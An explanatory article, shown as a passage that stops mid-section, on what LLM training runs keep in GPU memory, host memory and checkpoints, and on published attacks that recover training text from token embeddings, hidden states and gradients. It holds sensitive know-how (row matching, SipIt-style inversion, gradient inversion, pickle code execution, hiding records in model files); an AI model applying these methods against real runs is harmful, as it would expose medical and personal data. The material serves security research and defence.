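# Security of token embeddings in GPU memory and of checkpoint files during deep-learning training

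## What a training run holds in memory and saves to disk

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps to improve its predictions on a set of examples. Large language models are trained on graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU has its own fast memory, and the server around it has ordinary memory, called host memory. Both lose their contents when the power goes off. Large runs last for weeks and break down often. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B occupied 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and hit a failure every 2.8 hours. Training programs therefore write checkpoints, saved copies of their state, to disk at intervals and resume from the latest one after a crash.

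Memory and checkpoints both hold data that outsiders may want. A large model's weights can cost millions of dollars to produce, and the text it trains on may include medical records or unpublished source code. Most published attacks on memory targeted inference (running a finished model) rather than training. Whether they also work against training depends on what a training run keeps in memory and on disk, and for how long.

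### One training step

Llama 3 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights whose files Meta has published, is a convenient example. Its training text starts on disk. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah et al., 2026) traces the route from there to the GPU. The operating system reads the file and keeps a copy in its page cache, a part of host memory. Worker processes parse the text, and a tokenizer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an integer. The data loader, which runs these workers, groups the integers into a batch. It commonly copies the batch into page-locked memory, which is host memory that the operating system cannot move, and the GPU fetches it from there.

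The text and its integer form sit in several places in host memory before the GPU receives them. The operating system can also write parts of host memory to disk. When Andersen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model under a host-memory limit of 1 GiB, the operating system moved 1.1 GiB of rarely used pages to swap space, an overflow area on disk, and training ran no slower. Swapped pages can contain anything the process had in memory, and an operator who watches only training speed would have no reason to look for them.

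On the GPU a batch of text is small. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, continued the training of Llama 3.1 8B on medical text with four sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time, or 8,192 integers. The model's first operation on them is a lookup. The embedding table holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the GPU copies out the row that belongs to each integer. Each copied row is a token embedding. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, and every layer computes a new vector, a hidden state, for each token position, mixing in information from earlier positions. After the last layer the model multiplies each hidden state by an output matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities p. The loss measures how badly these probabilities predicted the tokens that actually came next:

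L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

In this formula, the x are the tokens and T is the number of predictions. The correct answers are the batch's own tokens, shifted by one place, so the integer token IDs stay on the GPU alongside the vectors.

The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers and computes the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It needs the activations, which are the intermediate values of the forward pass, so token embeddings and hidden states usually stay in GPU memory until the backward pass has reached their layer. Many programs save memory by keeping the activations of only some layers and recomputing the rest. *MegaTrain* (2026), which describes a system for training very large models on a single GPU, keeps one set of activations every few layers. Engineers call this technique activation checkpointing, which is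 misleading here because the technique by itself writes nothing to disk.

When several GPUs train together, each computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The GPUs then exchange and combine their gradients, so gradients also travel over the links between machines. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts this exchange as a separate step between the backward pass and the update.

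Last comes the optimizer, which changes the weights. The usual choice for language models is Adam. For every weight w it keeps two running averages, m of the gradient and v of the gradient's square, which engineers call the first and second moments. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds*, give the formulas, here for update number t:

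m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · [m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)] / (√[v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)] + ε)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the two divisors in the last line correct for both averages starting at zero. Zhang and colleagues use the customary constants β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. With these, a gradient's share in m halves about every 7 steps, and the share of its square in v halves about every 700. The moments therefore contain information about recent batches, with older batches counting for less, and the program has to keep them for the whole run.

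Weights and moments change only during this update. They stay fixed through the forward and backward passes, which take up most of each step in measurements by Maurya and colleagues. Their system copies checkpoints in the background during these passes. For the same reason, an intruder who quickly copied GPU memory at a random moment would most likely get a consistent set of weights.

### Three things called embeddings

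"Embedding" can mean the embedding table, the vectors of the current batch or sometimes later hidden states. An attacker learns very different things from each.

The embedding table is part of the weights, and every full checkpoint includes it. In Llama 3 8B it has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million numbers, which take up 1.05 GB at 16 bits each. The table has a row for every token in the vocabulary, whatever text the batch contains, so someone who obtains it cannot tell from it which text the GPU is processing.

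Token embeddings belong to one batch and are needed for a single step. In the setup of Sun and colleagues, a batch of 8,192 tokens produces 8,192 vectors, about 67 MB, in the order of the text. A word has the same vector each time it occurs. A hidden state also consists of 4,096 numbers, but it depends on the preceding text as well, so the same word gives different vectors in different sentences. Storing one hidden state per position for each of the 32 layers takes about 2.1 GB for this batch, and the layers' internal values add to that.

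A checkpoint normally contains the embedding table but not the token embeddings or hidden states from any batch. Someone who steals the file would have to get those vectors from live memory or from memory residue, the data left in memory after a program has finished using it.

### Sizes for an 8-billion-parameter model

In the common training recipe, each weight takes up 16 bytes of lasting memory, according to *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The forward and backward passes use 16-bit weights for speed. Very small updates would be lost to 16-bit rounding, so the optimizer updates a separate 32-bit copy, called the master weights.

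| State | Bytes per weight | Size for 8 billion weights | In a full checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB | Yes |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 16 GB | Normally no |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 32 GB | Yes |
| Adam's two moments | 8 | 64 GB | Yes |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB in memory | 112 GB on disk |

The checkpoint file is seven times the size of the 16-bit model, and the master weights and moments account for 96 GB of it. Sun and colleagues measured 112.47 GB for Llama 3 8B. Nearly all of the excess over 112 GB is because the model has 8.03 billion weights rather than an even 8 billion. Their training run on medical text saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and its sixteen full checkpoints totaled 1,799.52 GB.

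Activations take up memory in addition to the 128 GB. They grow with the length and number of sequences, and for large batches they can fill nearly all of the memory in use, according to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026).

Other training recipes use different amounts of memory and disk space. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes keeping Adam's moments in 16 bits, which halves their size. *BitSparse* (2026) notes that Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one average per weight instead of two. It also notes that applying each gradient as soon as it is computed avoids storing the full set. Andersen and colleagues kept both weights and moments in 16 bits, and their checkpoint of a 3.2-billion-weight Llama model took only 18 GiB, about 6 bytes per weight. File size is still a fair clue to a file's contents. For example, a 16 GB file for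 an 8-billion-weight model probably contains the weights but no optimizer state.

The 128 GB of training state does not fit on an 80 GB GPU, so training programs divide it. Sun and colleagues spread it over eight GPUs, each of which held an eighth and fetched the missing pieces of a layer just before computing with it. An intruder who could read one of those GPUs would find a fraction of the weights but all the text in that GPU's part of the batch. Yang and colleagues' system, SlideDP, instead keeps the master weights and moments in host memory and passes temporary 16-bit copies of the layers through the GPU a few at a time. For the 8-billion-weight model, that would put 96 of the 128 GB outside the GPU. Some related systems also use solid-state disks, which puts part of the live training state on disk before anyone saves a checkpoint.

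### What else is in the file

A run can resume exactly where it stopped only if the checkpoint also includes several smaller items. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpointing system that ByteDance runs on tens of thousands of GPUs. The system saves the weights and optimizer state from GPU memory. It also saves the state of the random-number generator, the step count, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the data loader from host memory. The data loader's state includes the paths to the source datasets, the proportions in which the run samples from them, and its position in each.

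The loader state also includes a token buffer, which holds samples the loader has read but not yet assembled into a batch. The checkpoint can therefore contain training text that can be read without analyzing the weights. Wan and colleagues mention a configuration in which the state of four loader processes came to about 1 GB.

Frameworks add their own items to checkpoints. PyTorch Lightning, a library that automates training, saves the settings with which the program created the model and its data module, according to the documentation page *Saving and loading checkpoints (basic)*. These settings can contain file paths, and nothing stops a careless programmer from including a password or access key. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, found that model files may hold the names of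 variables in the dataset. They also warn that some older kinds of model, such as support vector machines, store training examples because they need them to make predictions. Neural networks do not need stored examples to make predictions.

Checkpoint files normally omit gradients because the run computes new ones at the next step. LowDiff, a system built by Yao and colleagues, is an exception. It writes compressed gradients to storage as often as every step to record what has changed since the last full checkpoint. After a crash, it feeds them through Adam again to rebuild the later state. This is efficient for recovery, but it leaves a series of per-step gradients on disk that an ordinary run would discard.

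A program can save a checkpoint in any format under any file extension. PyTorch, the framework beneath most of these systems, uses pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, and since version 1.6 has packed the result in a zip-based file. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) presents .pt and .pth as conventional extensions, with .tar for checkpoints that include optimizer state. PyTorch Lightning uses .ckpt. In the forum thread *What does .pth mean in torch.save?*, one user supposes that the extension means nothing in particular, and another notes that Python already uses .pth for unrelated files that point to directories. The format matters for security because a pickle file can run code when a program loads it, whereas safetensors, a newer format, stores only arrays of numbers and descriptive metadata.

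### Saving while training continues

Synchronous saving stops training until the file is on disk. Asynchronous saving stops it only while the program copies the state from the GPU to host memory; a background task then writes the copy to disk. Orbax's *Asynchronous Checkpointing* explains, for the JAX framework, that training must pause during the copying because an update partway through would corrupt the checkpoint. When Andersen and colleagues timed both methods on their 18 GiB checkpoint, the synchronous save held up training for 28.6 seconds and the asynchronous one for 8.4.

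Asynchronous saving requires another copy of the training state in host memory. For the 8-billion-weight model, each save in progress takes about 112 GB, and copies accumulate if the program starts saves faster than the disk can write them. In PyTorch's guide *Asynchronous Saving with Distributed Checkpoint (DCP)*, Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend one save at a time for most users. They also describe a faster variant that keeps a page-locked buffer in host memory for the whole life of the program instead of releasing it between saves. Anyone able to read host memory could then find a recent checkpoint there at almost any time, even in a run that otherwise keeps its weights on the GPU. The ordinary variant reduces this exposure by releasing the buffer, though releasing it does not in itself erase its contents.

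### Five kinds of attacker

Jefferson and colleagues, writing about models that leave secure health-data facilities, distinguish black-box access, where someone can only submit inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access, where someone has the model file and can inspect it. White-box access is generally riskier. Attackers on memory and checkpoints target the model's internals or its data, and they differ mainly in where they start.

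A *co-tenant* is another user or program on the same physical GPU or server. Co-tenants are common where cloud providers rent out shares of a machine. They have no right to anyone else's data and need a flaw in the separation between users to access it. A flaw on the GPU may expose the current batch, the hidden states, the gradients and that GPU's part of the weights.

A *machine administrator* controls the operating system, or the software beneath it that runs virtual machines. This may be an employee of the cloud provider or an intruder with the same powers. On an unprotected machine, an administrator can read host memory, including waiting batches and asynchronous copies, without exploiting a flaw, and can usually read GPU memory too. Confidential computing addresses this threat with hardware protection meant to keep data secret from the machine's own operator.

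A *person with physical access* can touch the equipment, for instance to remove a disk or attach instruments to the connections between a processor and its memory. Passwords and file permissions offer little protection against such a person.

A *reader of storage* can open checkpoint files but not change them, perhaps through a leaked password or a badly configured cloud folder. They see no activations and normally no gradients, but they have plenty of time to study the files and often have many of them. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance keeps all its checkpoints for traceability and moves older ones to cheaper disks. Over six months, they counted 19,844 times that evaluation tasks alone needed a checkpoint rearranged for a different set of GPUs, and each such task requires read access.

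A *writer to storage* can alter or replace a checkpoint. They can also use a checkpoint to take data out. Jefferson and colleagues describe insiders who hide records inside a model file before exporting it from a secure facility. The file has ample room for the records because it is large, and no human can read it to find them. More often, the danger is to whoever loads the file next. Their program loads the altered weights or, if the format is pickle, may run the attacker's code with the program's access to GPU and host memory.

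## Recovering text from token embeddings and hidden states

Integer token IDs are the easiest data in GPU memory to turn back into text, because anyone with the tokenizer can decode them. In Sun and colleagues' 8,192-token batch, the IDs take up only 64 KB in PyTorch's usual 64-bit format, while the hidden states take up about 32,000 times as much. An intruder who obtains only a fragment of memory will therefore probably have vectors and no token IDs. Vectors also cross the network when different machines hold different layers. Nearly all experiments on such vectors were done during inference rather than training.

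### Matching a vector to a row

Whoever has both a token embedding and the embedding table can find the token by looking for the matching row. Take a table with four tokens and two numbers per row:

| Token ID | Token | Row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | has | (−0.5, 0.4) |
| 1 | the | (0.2, 0.9) |
| 2 | asthma | (0.6, −0.7) |
| 3 | patient | (0.8, 0.1) |

Suppose an intruder copies four vectors from memory, in this order: (0.2, 0.9), (0.8, 0.1), (−0.5, 0.4), (0.6, −0.7). They match rows 1, 3, 0 and 2 of the embedding table, so the text is "the patient has asthma". For a real batch on Llama 3 8B, the intruder compares 8,192 vectors with 128,256 rows. That is about a billion comparisons, which one GPU can do in seconds.

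The match does not have to be exact. If noise had changed the second vector to (0.7, 0.2), the nearest row would still be "patient", at a distance of 0.14, and the next nearest, "the", would be 0.86 away. *Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this form of the attack, in which the attacker ranks all tokens by their distance from the vector and keeps the closest few. *OSNIP* (2026), which proposes a rival defense, argues that adding noise on purpose helps little, because noise weak enough to keep the model useful leaves each vector close to its original row. Shuffling is also a weak defense, because attackers can often re-identify permuted embeddings by matching them to a public set, as *DeepInvert* (2026) notes.

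An intruder without the embedding table may still be able to recover the text. Fine-tuning usually starts from a published model, whose table is probably close enough to use instead. Token frequencies can also help, because a token has the same vector each time it occurs, so a batch of token embeddings resembles text in a simple substitution cipher.

### Why a hidden state identifies its text

An attacker can't look up a hidden state in a table, because each one depends on all the text before it. The attacker could in principle run the model on every possible text and compare the results, but Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² texts of 20 tokens. It was also unclear whether only one text could produce a given hidden state, because some operations inside a model discard information when taken alone. Normalization, for example, gives nearly the same output for two vectors that differ only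 in scale.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts almost never end in the same hidden state. Let s and s′ be two texts, θ the model's weights after training, and r the last layer's hidden state at the final token. With probability one over the random starting weights,

s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the weights:

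h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The model's building blocks are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, which randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing on. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights for which the two states differ, so h is not zero everywhere. They then show that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume onto a set of zero volume, so the two states almost surely still differ after training.

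The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. It assumes a finite vocabulary and text length, smooth activation functions, and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Training must use a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, on the full dataset or on batches. The theorem does not cover the Adam optimizer. Someone could break the property deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical rows in the embedding table.

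The proof also assumes exact numbers, whereas a GPU rounds, so two states that differ in theory could become equal after rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no equal states in any model or layer they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, against a threshold of 0.000001 for counting two states as equal. Meta trained Llama with a variant of Adam, so the proof's omission of Adam seems to matter little in practice.

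Coarser rounding can make the hidden states of different inputs identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no such collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found some with 4-bit activations, mostly in the deeper layers. Training runs commonly keep activations in 16 bits.

### Recovering the text one token at a time

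Nikolaou and colleagues used the theorem to build an algorithm, SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states of every position at one layer. The hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so an attacker who has recovered the earlier tokens only has to identify the current one.

With the four-word vocabulary above, the attacker first runs the model on each word alone and keeps "the", whose state matches the first captured state. The attacker then tries "the has", "the the", "the asthma" and "the patient", and only "the patient" matches the second state. Two more rounds complete the sentence. This takes at most 4 × 4 = 16 trials, although there are 256 possible texts of four words. In general, a text of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials instead of Vᵀ. For 20 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, the limit is about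 2.6 million trials. SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to try likely candidates first.

SipIt still picks the right token when the captured states contain some error, as long as the error is smaller than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position.

On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, in 28 seconds on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method does not rely on the text making sense. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. In a second test, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SipIt recovered all the tokens of 50 ten-token prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. The rounding affected only the weights, so this result does not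 conflict with the coincidences found with 4-bit activations.

Llama took 549 seconds per ten-token prompt. At that rate, the 8,192-token batch would take one such GPU more than five days, and longer in practice because long texts take more computation per token. An attacker could reduce the time by working on the batch's four sequences in parallel.

*Hidden No More*, presented earlier in 2025, had already reported nearly perfect recovery of prompts from the hidden states of several openly published models, and SipIt then added a guarantee of exact recovery.

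*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studied a slower variant on GPT-2 Small. For each position, the program starts with an arbitrary input vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's last-layer output approaches the captured state. It then looks up the nearest rows of the embedding table and tests them in turn. The program recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidate rows, and 97.5% with 10,000 rows, about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

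The wider window accounts for only part of the gain, because the better configuration also took twice as many adjustment steps. In a separate test with the window held at 2,000, that number of steps brought exact recovery to about 84%. The two headline figures come from different samples, of 450 and 200 prompts. On a shared set of 100 prompts, Słowikowski and Majewski measured 73% and 96% for their two configurations. SipIt's published code reached 100% on the same set and was at least 27 times as fast.

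Most of the errors in their study involved very common tokens such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose rows lie close together in the embedding table. The program recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably, which are usually what an attacker wants. The attacker can also tell which recoveries failed without seeing the original text, by running the recovered text through the model. If every token is right, this reproduces the captured states almost perfectly; otherwise, the mismatch jumps at the first wrong token.

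### Longer texts and missing weights

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on texts of up to 4,112 tokens, using six Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion weights. When the attacker has the weights, their method adjusts the input vectors of all positions together until the chosen layer's output matches the captured states, then applies row matching. For deep layers, where the gradients become unstable, it narrows the search by building each input vector from a fixed set of 4,096 basis vectors.

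The F1 score combines the share of the original tokens recovered with the share of the output that is correct; 100 is perfect. The longest text, a medical consultation, was recovered from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with an F1 score of 86.9. With the best settings, the average score for the 25 longest texts in each of two medical datasets was about 97. None of these long texts was recovered without an error, but a typical mistake, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", would rarely stop a reader from understanding the text. On a Qwen model specialized in programming, half or more of the long coding prompts were recovered exactly.

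Depth gives some protection. These are their results for short texts of up to 63 tokens on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers:

| Layer | Token F1 | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also found that text is easier to recover from early layers than from late ones. SipIt's perfect scores suggest that the last layer still contains the information, and that recovery declines because the search is harder.

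Losing access to the weights hurts the attacker more. Dong and colleagues tried using Llama 3 to invert hidden states from two models derived from it, a medical version and Llama 3.1. Even after they trained Llama 3 to imitate the target, the average score did not exceed 43. They also trained a separate model to translate hidden states into text, using pairs of the two that an attacker can collect by querying the target. This model scored 96.9 on short texts resembling its training examples and 65.8 on a different set of texts, but it could not meaningfully reconstruct long coding prompts.

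### What a single vector gives away

Programs often keep only one vector per text, for search or monitoring. The last token's state identifies the whole text, by the theorem, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to recover the text from that vector alone. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the text a trained decoder can recover. They trained a small network on 640,000 passages to convert a last-token state into inputs for a second language model, which writes the reconstruction.

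For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the reconstruction contained roughly half of the original tokens. The overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, though the reconstructions preserved the general topic better. On short clinical summaries, the decoder's output kept some of the medical content but added false details, including an implausible body mass index. An intruder with a single vector would therefore learn roughly what a text is about but could not trust the details.

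An attacker who wants to learn something about a person may not need to recover the text. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vectors made from hospital notes reveal the race recorded in the patient's file. Llama 3.1 8B produced the vectors from the notes without seeing the race field. A simple classifier reached about 23% accuracy from the last-token vector and about 32% from the average of all the token vectors, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common categories. Neither result is accurate enough to identify one patient's race with confidence, but the second is well above chance. Such classifiers need labeled examples, but *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues) describes an attack on distributed inference that does not, because it matches hidden states directly against candidate attributes.

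Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the information through adversarial training. While they fine-tuned the model to write summaries, a classifier predicted race from the last-token vector, and the training procedure adjusted the model to make that classifier fail. At the best checkpoint, accuracy on this vector fell to between 20% and 21%, and the summaries remained good. Accuracy on the average vector was still about 32%, and targeting that vector directly reduced it to 31% at best. After 800 further training steps, accuracy on the last-token vector rose again to about 23%.

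The method has some value for a system that exports only one vector. Someone who reads GPU memory has the states of all positions and can compute the average, or any other summary, from them.

### Noise as a defense

Most proposals for protecting vectors add random noise, and the results depend on how much detail the vectors must preserve. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) tested search vectors that each represent a whole text. Strong noise roughly halved the recovery of words but made the vectors useless for searching, and weaker noise did not stop the attack. Sorting texts into a few classes takes much less detail than search. In one classification test in *ALGEN* (2025), moderate noise cut the text-recovery score from 25 to 12, while classification accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 87.5%.

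Language models need more detail because they have to predict exact words. Dong and colleagues added noise to the input embeddings of Llama 3 8B and measured its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. At a noise level that pushed accuracy below 40%, their trained inverter recovered text almost as well as it did without noise. Five times as much noise stopped the inverter but also reduced the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Adding noise to the hidden states under differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one input, had a similar effect. Rounding the model to 4 or 8 bits barely affected recovery.

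*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports the best result for defenders. It averages the vectors of every four tokens before adding noise, and an existing inversion attack then recovered no meaningful words. That attack was designed for single-vector embeddings, so one built for averaged blocks might do better. Noise also protects less against an intruder in the GPU's memory than against someone who receives the vectors over a network, because the clean vectors may still be in memory.

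### What changes during training

In some respects, training is easier to attack than inference. SipIt needs the states of all positions at one layer, which a training program keeps for the backward pass. It also needs the exact weights that produced those states, and a copy of the memory made between two optimizer updates can contain both. The attacker can then run SipIt on that copy even after training has changed the weights. These points are deduced from how training works, because Nikolaou and colleagues tested finished models.

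Dropout, which some training runs use to prevent overfitting, can make recovery harder. It sets a random share of the values to zero and scales up the rest. The hidden states then depend on these random choices as well as on the text, so an attacker who tries candidate tokens without reproducing the choices may find no match within SipIt's tolerance. Dropout affects row matching less. If it removes 10% of a token embedding's entries, the cosine similarity between the result and the original row is still about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The program also has to keep the random choices, or the seed that generates them, in memory for the backward pass. Many large language models are trained without dropout.

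Dong and colleagues tested a defense during inference that applied dropout to hidden states after the model had computed them. Even when they removed 70% or more of the values, which reduced the model's performance to near chance, the recovered texts stayed similar in meaning to the originals. Dropout inside every layer, as in training, could affect the states differently.

An intruder will often have the hidden states without the matching weights, for instance when a run spreads its weights over eight GPUs and the intruder can read only one. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for this case. It studies fine-tuning in which six participants each hold some of the layers and pass activations along. The third participant follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the activations it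 receives from the second. It does not have the earlier layers.

This attacker runs Wikipedia text through the early layers of the public version of the model, trains a decoder to turn the resulting activations back into text, and applies the decoder to the activations from the private run. The method works because fine-tuning changes the early layers very little. The same text produced activations with almost identical directions before and after fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned for five passes over the private data to widen the difference.

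The victim models were GPT2-XL, Bloom 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the private data included invented personal records. From Llama 3's activations, the decoder recovered 42% of email addresses, 16% of phone numbers and 95% of birthdays without an error. For Bloom, the figures were 62%, 42% and 99%. When Dai and colleagues instead prompted the fine-tuned Llama 3 to reveal the same email addresses and phone numbers, they got none of them.

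The decoder had to share the victim's architecture. When the architectures differed, it failed almost completely on Bloom and Llama 3. Dai and colleagues do not say whether they recorded the activations during the training run or after its last pass, but their substitute model still worked despite being a full fine-tuning run behind the victim.

A model trained from scratch has no public version that an intruder could use in its place. An intruder who can also read storage could instead use the latest checkpoint, which was at most 100 steps old in the run of Sun and colleagues.

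## Recovering training text from gradients

By the end of the backward pass, most hidden states may be gone from GPU memory, but the gradient is complete and usually stays in memory until the program has updated the weights.

Most research on recovering text from gradients concerns federated learning, in which several organizations or devices, called clients, train one model together. Each client computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a central server. This lets hospitals, for example, train a shared model without exchanging patient records. The experiments use real training gradients, but mostly from fine-tuning on short texts in a laboratory. Most of them assume a passive attacker, who only reads the gradients. An active attacker also alters the model so that the clients' gradients reveal more.

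### Which words were in the batch

The embedding table has the simplest leak. Let E_v be the table's row for token v, and eₜ the token embedding at position t. Because eₜ is a copy of the row for token xₜ, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂L/∂E_v = Σ ∂L/∂eₜ, summed over the positions t where xₜ = v

If v does not occur in the batch, the sum has no terms and the row's gradient is exactly zero. Otherwise, the gradient is almost always nonzero, because several contributions would have to cancel exactly to make it zero.

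Take a vocabulary of six tokens and the sentence "the patient has asthma." The model reads the first four tokens and predicts the next one each time, so the full stop serves only as the last correct answer. With made-up numbers, the gradient might look like this:

| Token | Gradient of its row | The same, if input and output share one table |
|---|---|---|
| has | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| the | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.1) |
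| asthma | (−0.4, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.1) |
| patient | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−0.4, 0.5) |
| diabetes | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| . | (0, 0) | (0, −0.1) |

The middle column shows that the model read "has", "the", "asthma" and "patient", but not "diabetes". Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, credit this observation to earlier work by Melis and colleagues and call the leak "shallow" because it does not reveal the words' order. It is still easy to exploit. The 8,192-token batch of Sun and colleagues can affect at most 8,192 of the 128,256 rows in Llama 3 8B's table, so at least 93% of the rows would have a gradient of zero.

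The zeros disappear in models that use one table for both input and output, as GPT-2 does. (Llama 3 8B has two separate tables.) The output layer scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying its row by the hidden state hₜ, which adds a second term to each row's gradient:

(1/T) Σ [pₜ(v) − yₜ(v)] hₜ, summed over all positions t

Here pₜ(v) is the probability the model gave token v, and yₜ(v) is 1 if v was the correct token and 0 otherwise. The model gives every token some probability, so every row receives a contribution. The right-hand column of the table assumes an untrained model that gave each of the six tokens a probability of one sixth, so "diabetes" has a nonzero gradient too.

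The sizes of the gradient rows can still help an attacker. A trained model assigns tiny probabilities to most of a large vocabulary, so most absent tokens receive very small contributions, while a correct token to which the model assigned a low probability receives a large one. The same formula applies to a separate output matrix.

Many fine-tuning runs leave the embedding table unchanged, or "frozen", so they don't need to compute its gradient. Most newer attacks therefore work without that gradient.

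### From words to sentences

Zhu and colleagues showed that a gradient can reveal whole sentences. Their attacker starts with random vectors x′ in place of the token embeddings and random labels y′ in place of the correct answers, computes the gradient these would produce, and adjusts both to reduce its distance from the real gradient:

minimize ‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W(x, y)‖²

Once the two gradients nearly match, the attacker finds the row of the embedding table nearest to each vector. In tests on the language model BERT, this recovered most of the words of three sentences from a conference website. The method was slow on larger batches, and Zhu and colleagues report that it worked only up to a batch size of eight.

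*DAGER* (2024) replaced the gradual adjustment with a test that can check each token separately. It uses the query matrix W of an attention layer, one of the matrices that multiply the layer's input vectors. If Z is a table with one input vector per row, the layer computes Q = ZW, and the gradient of W is

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so it lies in their span, the set of all their weighted sums. If the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, the span fills only part of the space. The vector of any token in the batch lies in the span, and the vector of any other token almost certainly does not.

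Suppose a batch has two tokens with the three-dimensional input vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their span is the plane in which the first two numbers add up to the third. The attacker can calculate this plane from the gradient without knowing the vectors, then measure how far each vocabulary token is from it. The token at (1, 0, 1) passes because its distance is zero, while a token at (1, 1, 0) is 1.15 away and fails. If the batch had a third token outside the plane, the span would fill the whole space and every candidate would pass.

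The first layer's gradient gives the set of tokens. To put them in order, the attacker builds candidate sentences one token at a time, runs each through the first layer, and checks whether the resulting hidden state lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. As with SipIt, this works because each position in a GPT-style model depends only on earlier ones. In BERT, every position depends on the whole sentence, so the search grows much faster.

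*DAGER* reports nearly perfect recovery from batches of up to 128 short texts on Llama 2 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions. Each batch of 128 took more than two hours. On GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, the attack recovered a 512-token legal text perfectly but failed on a batch of 64 film reviews because it had too many tokens in total. Larger models can be easier targets because they usually have longer vectors.

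### Dropout, noise and larger batches

Early attacks often relied on settings that many real training runs do not use. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT with its embeddings frozen and dropout on. Dropout randomly removes values during training, so the gradient depends on which values were removed. Their attack, GRAB, estimates those random choices together with the text. It alternates between adjusting vectors and searching for a better word order.

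When dropout was off and the embeddings were trainable, GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the text. Under harder conditions, it recovered "mary is shorter than five feet." exactly but reconstructed "was the child running to the car?" as "was running to the car the child?" Feng and colleagues used short sentences, typically 3 to 27 words long.

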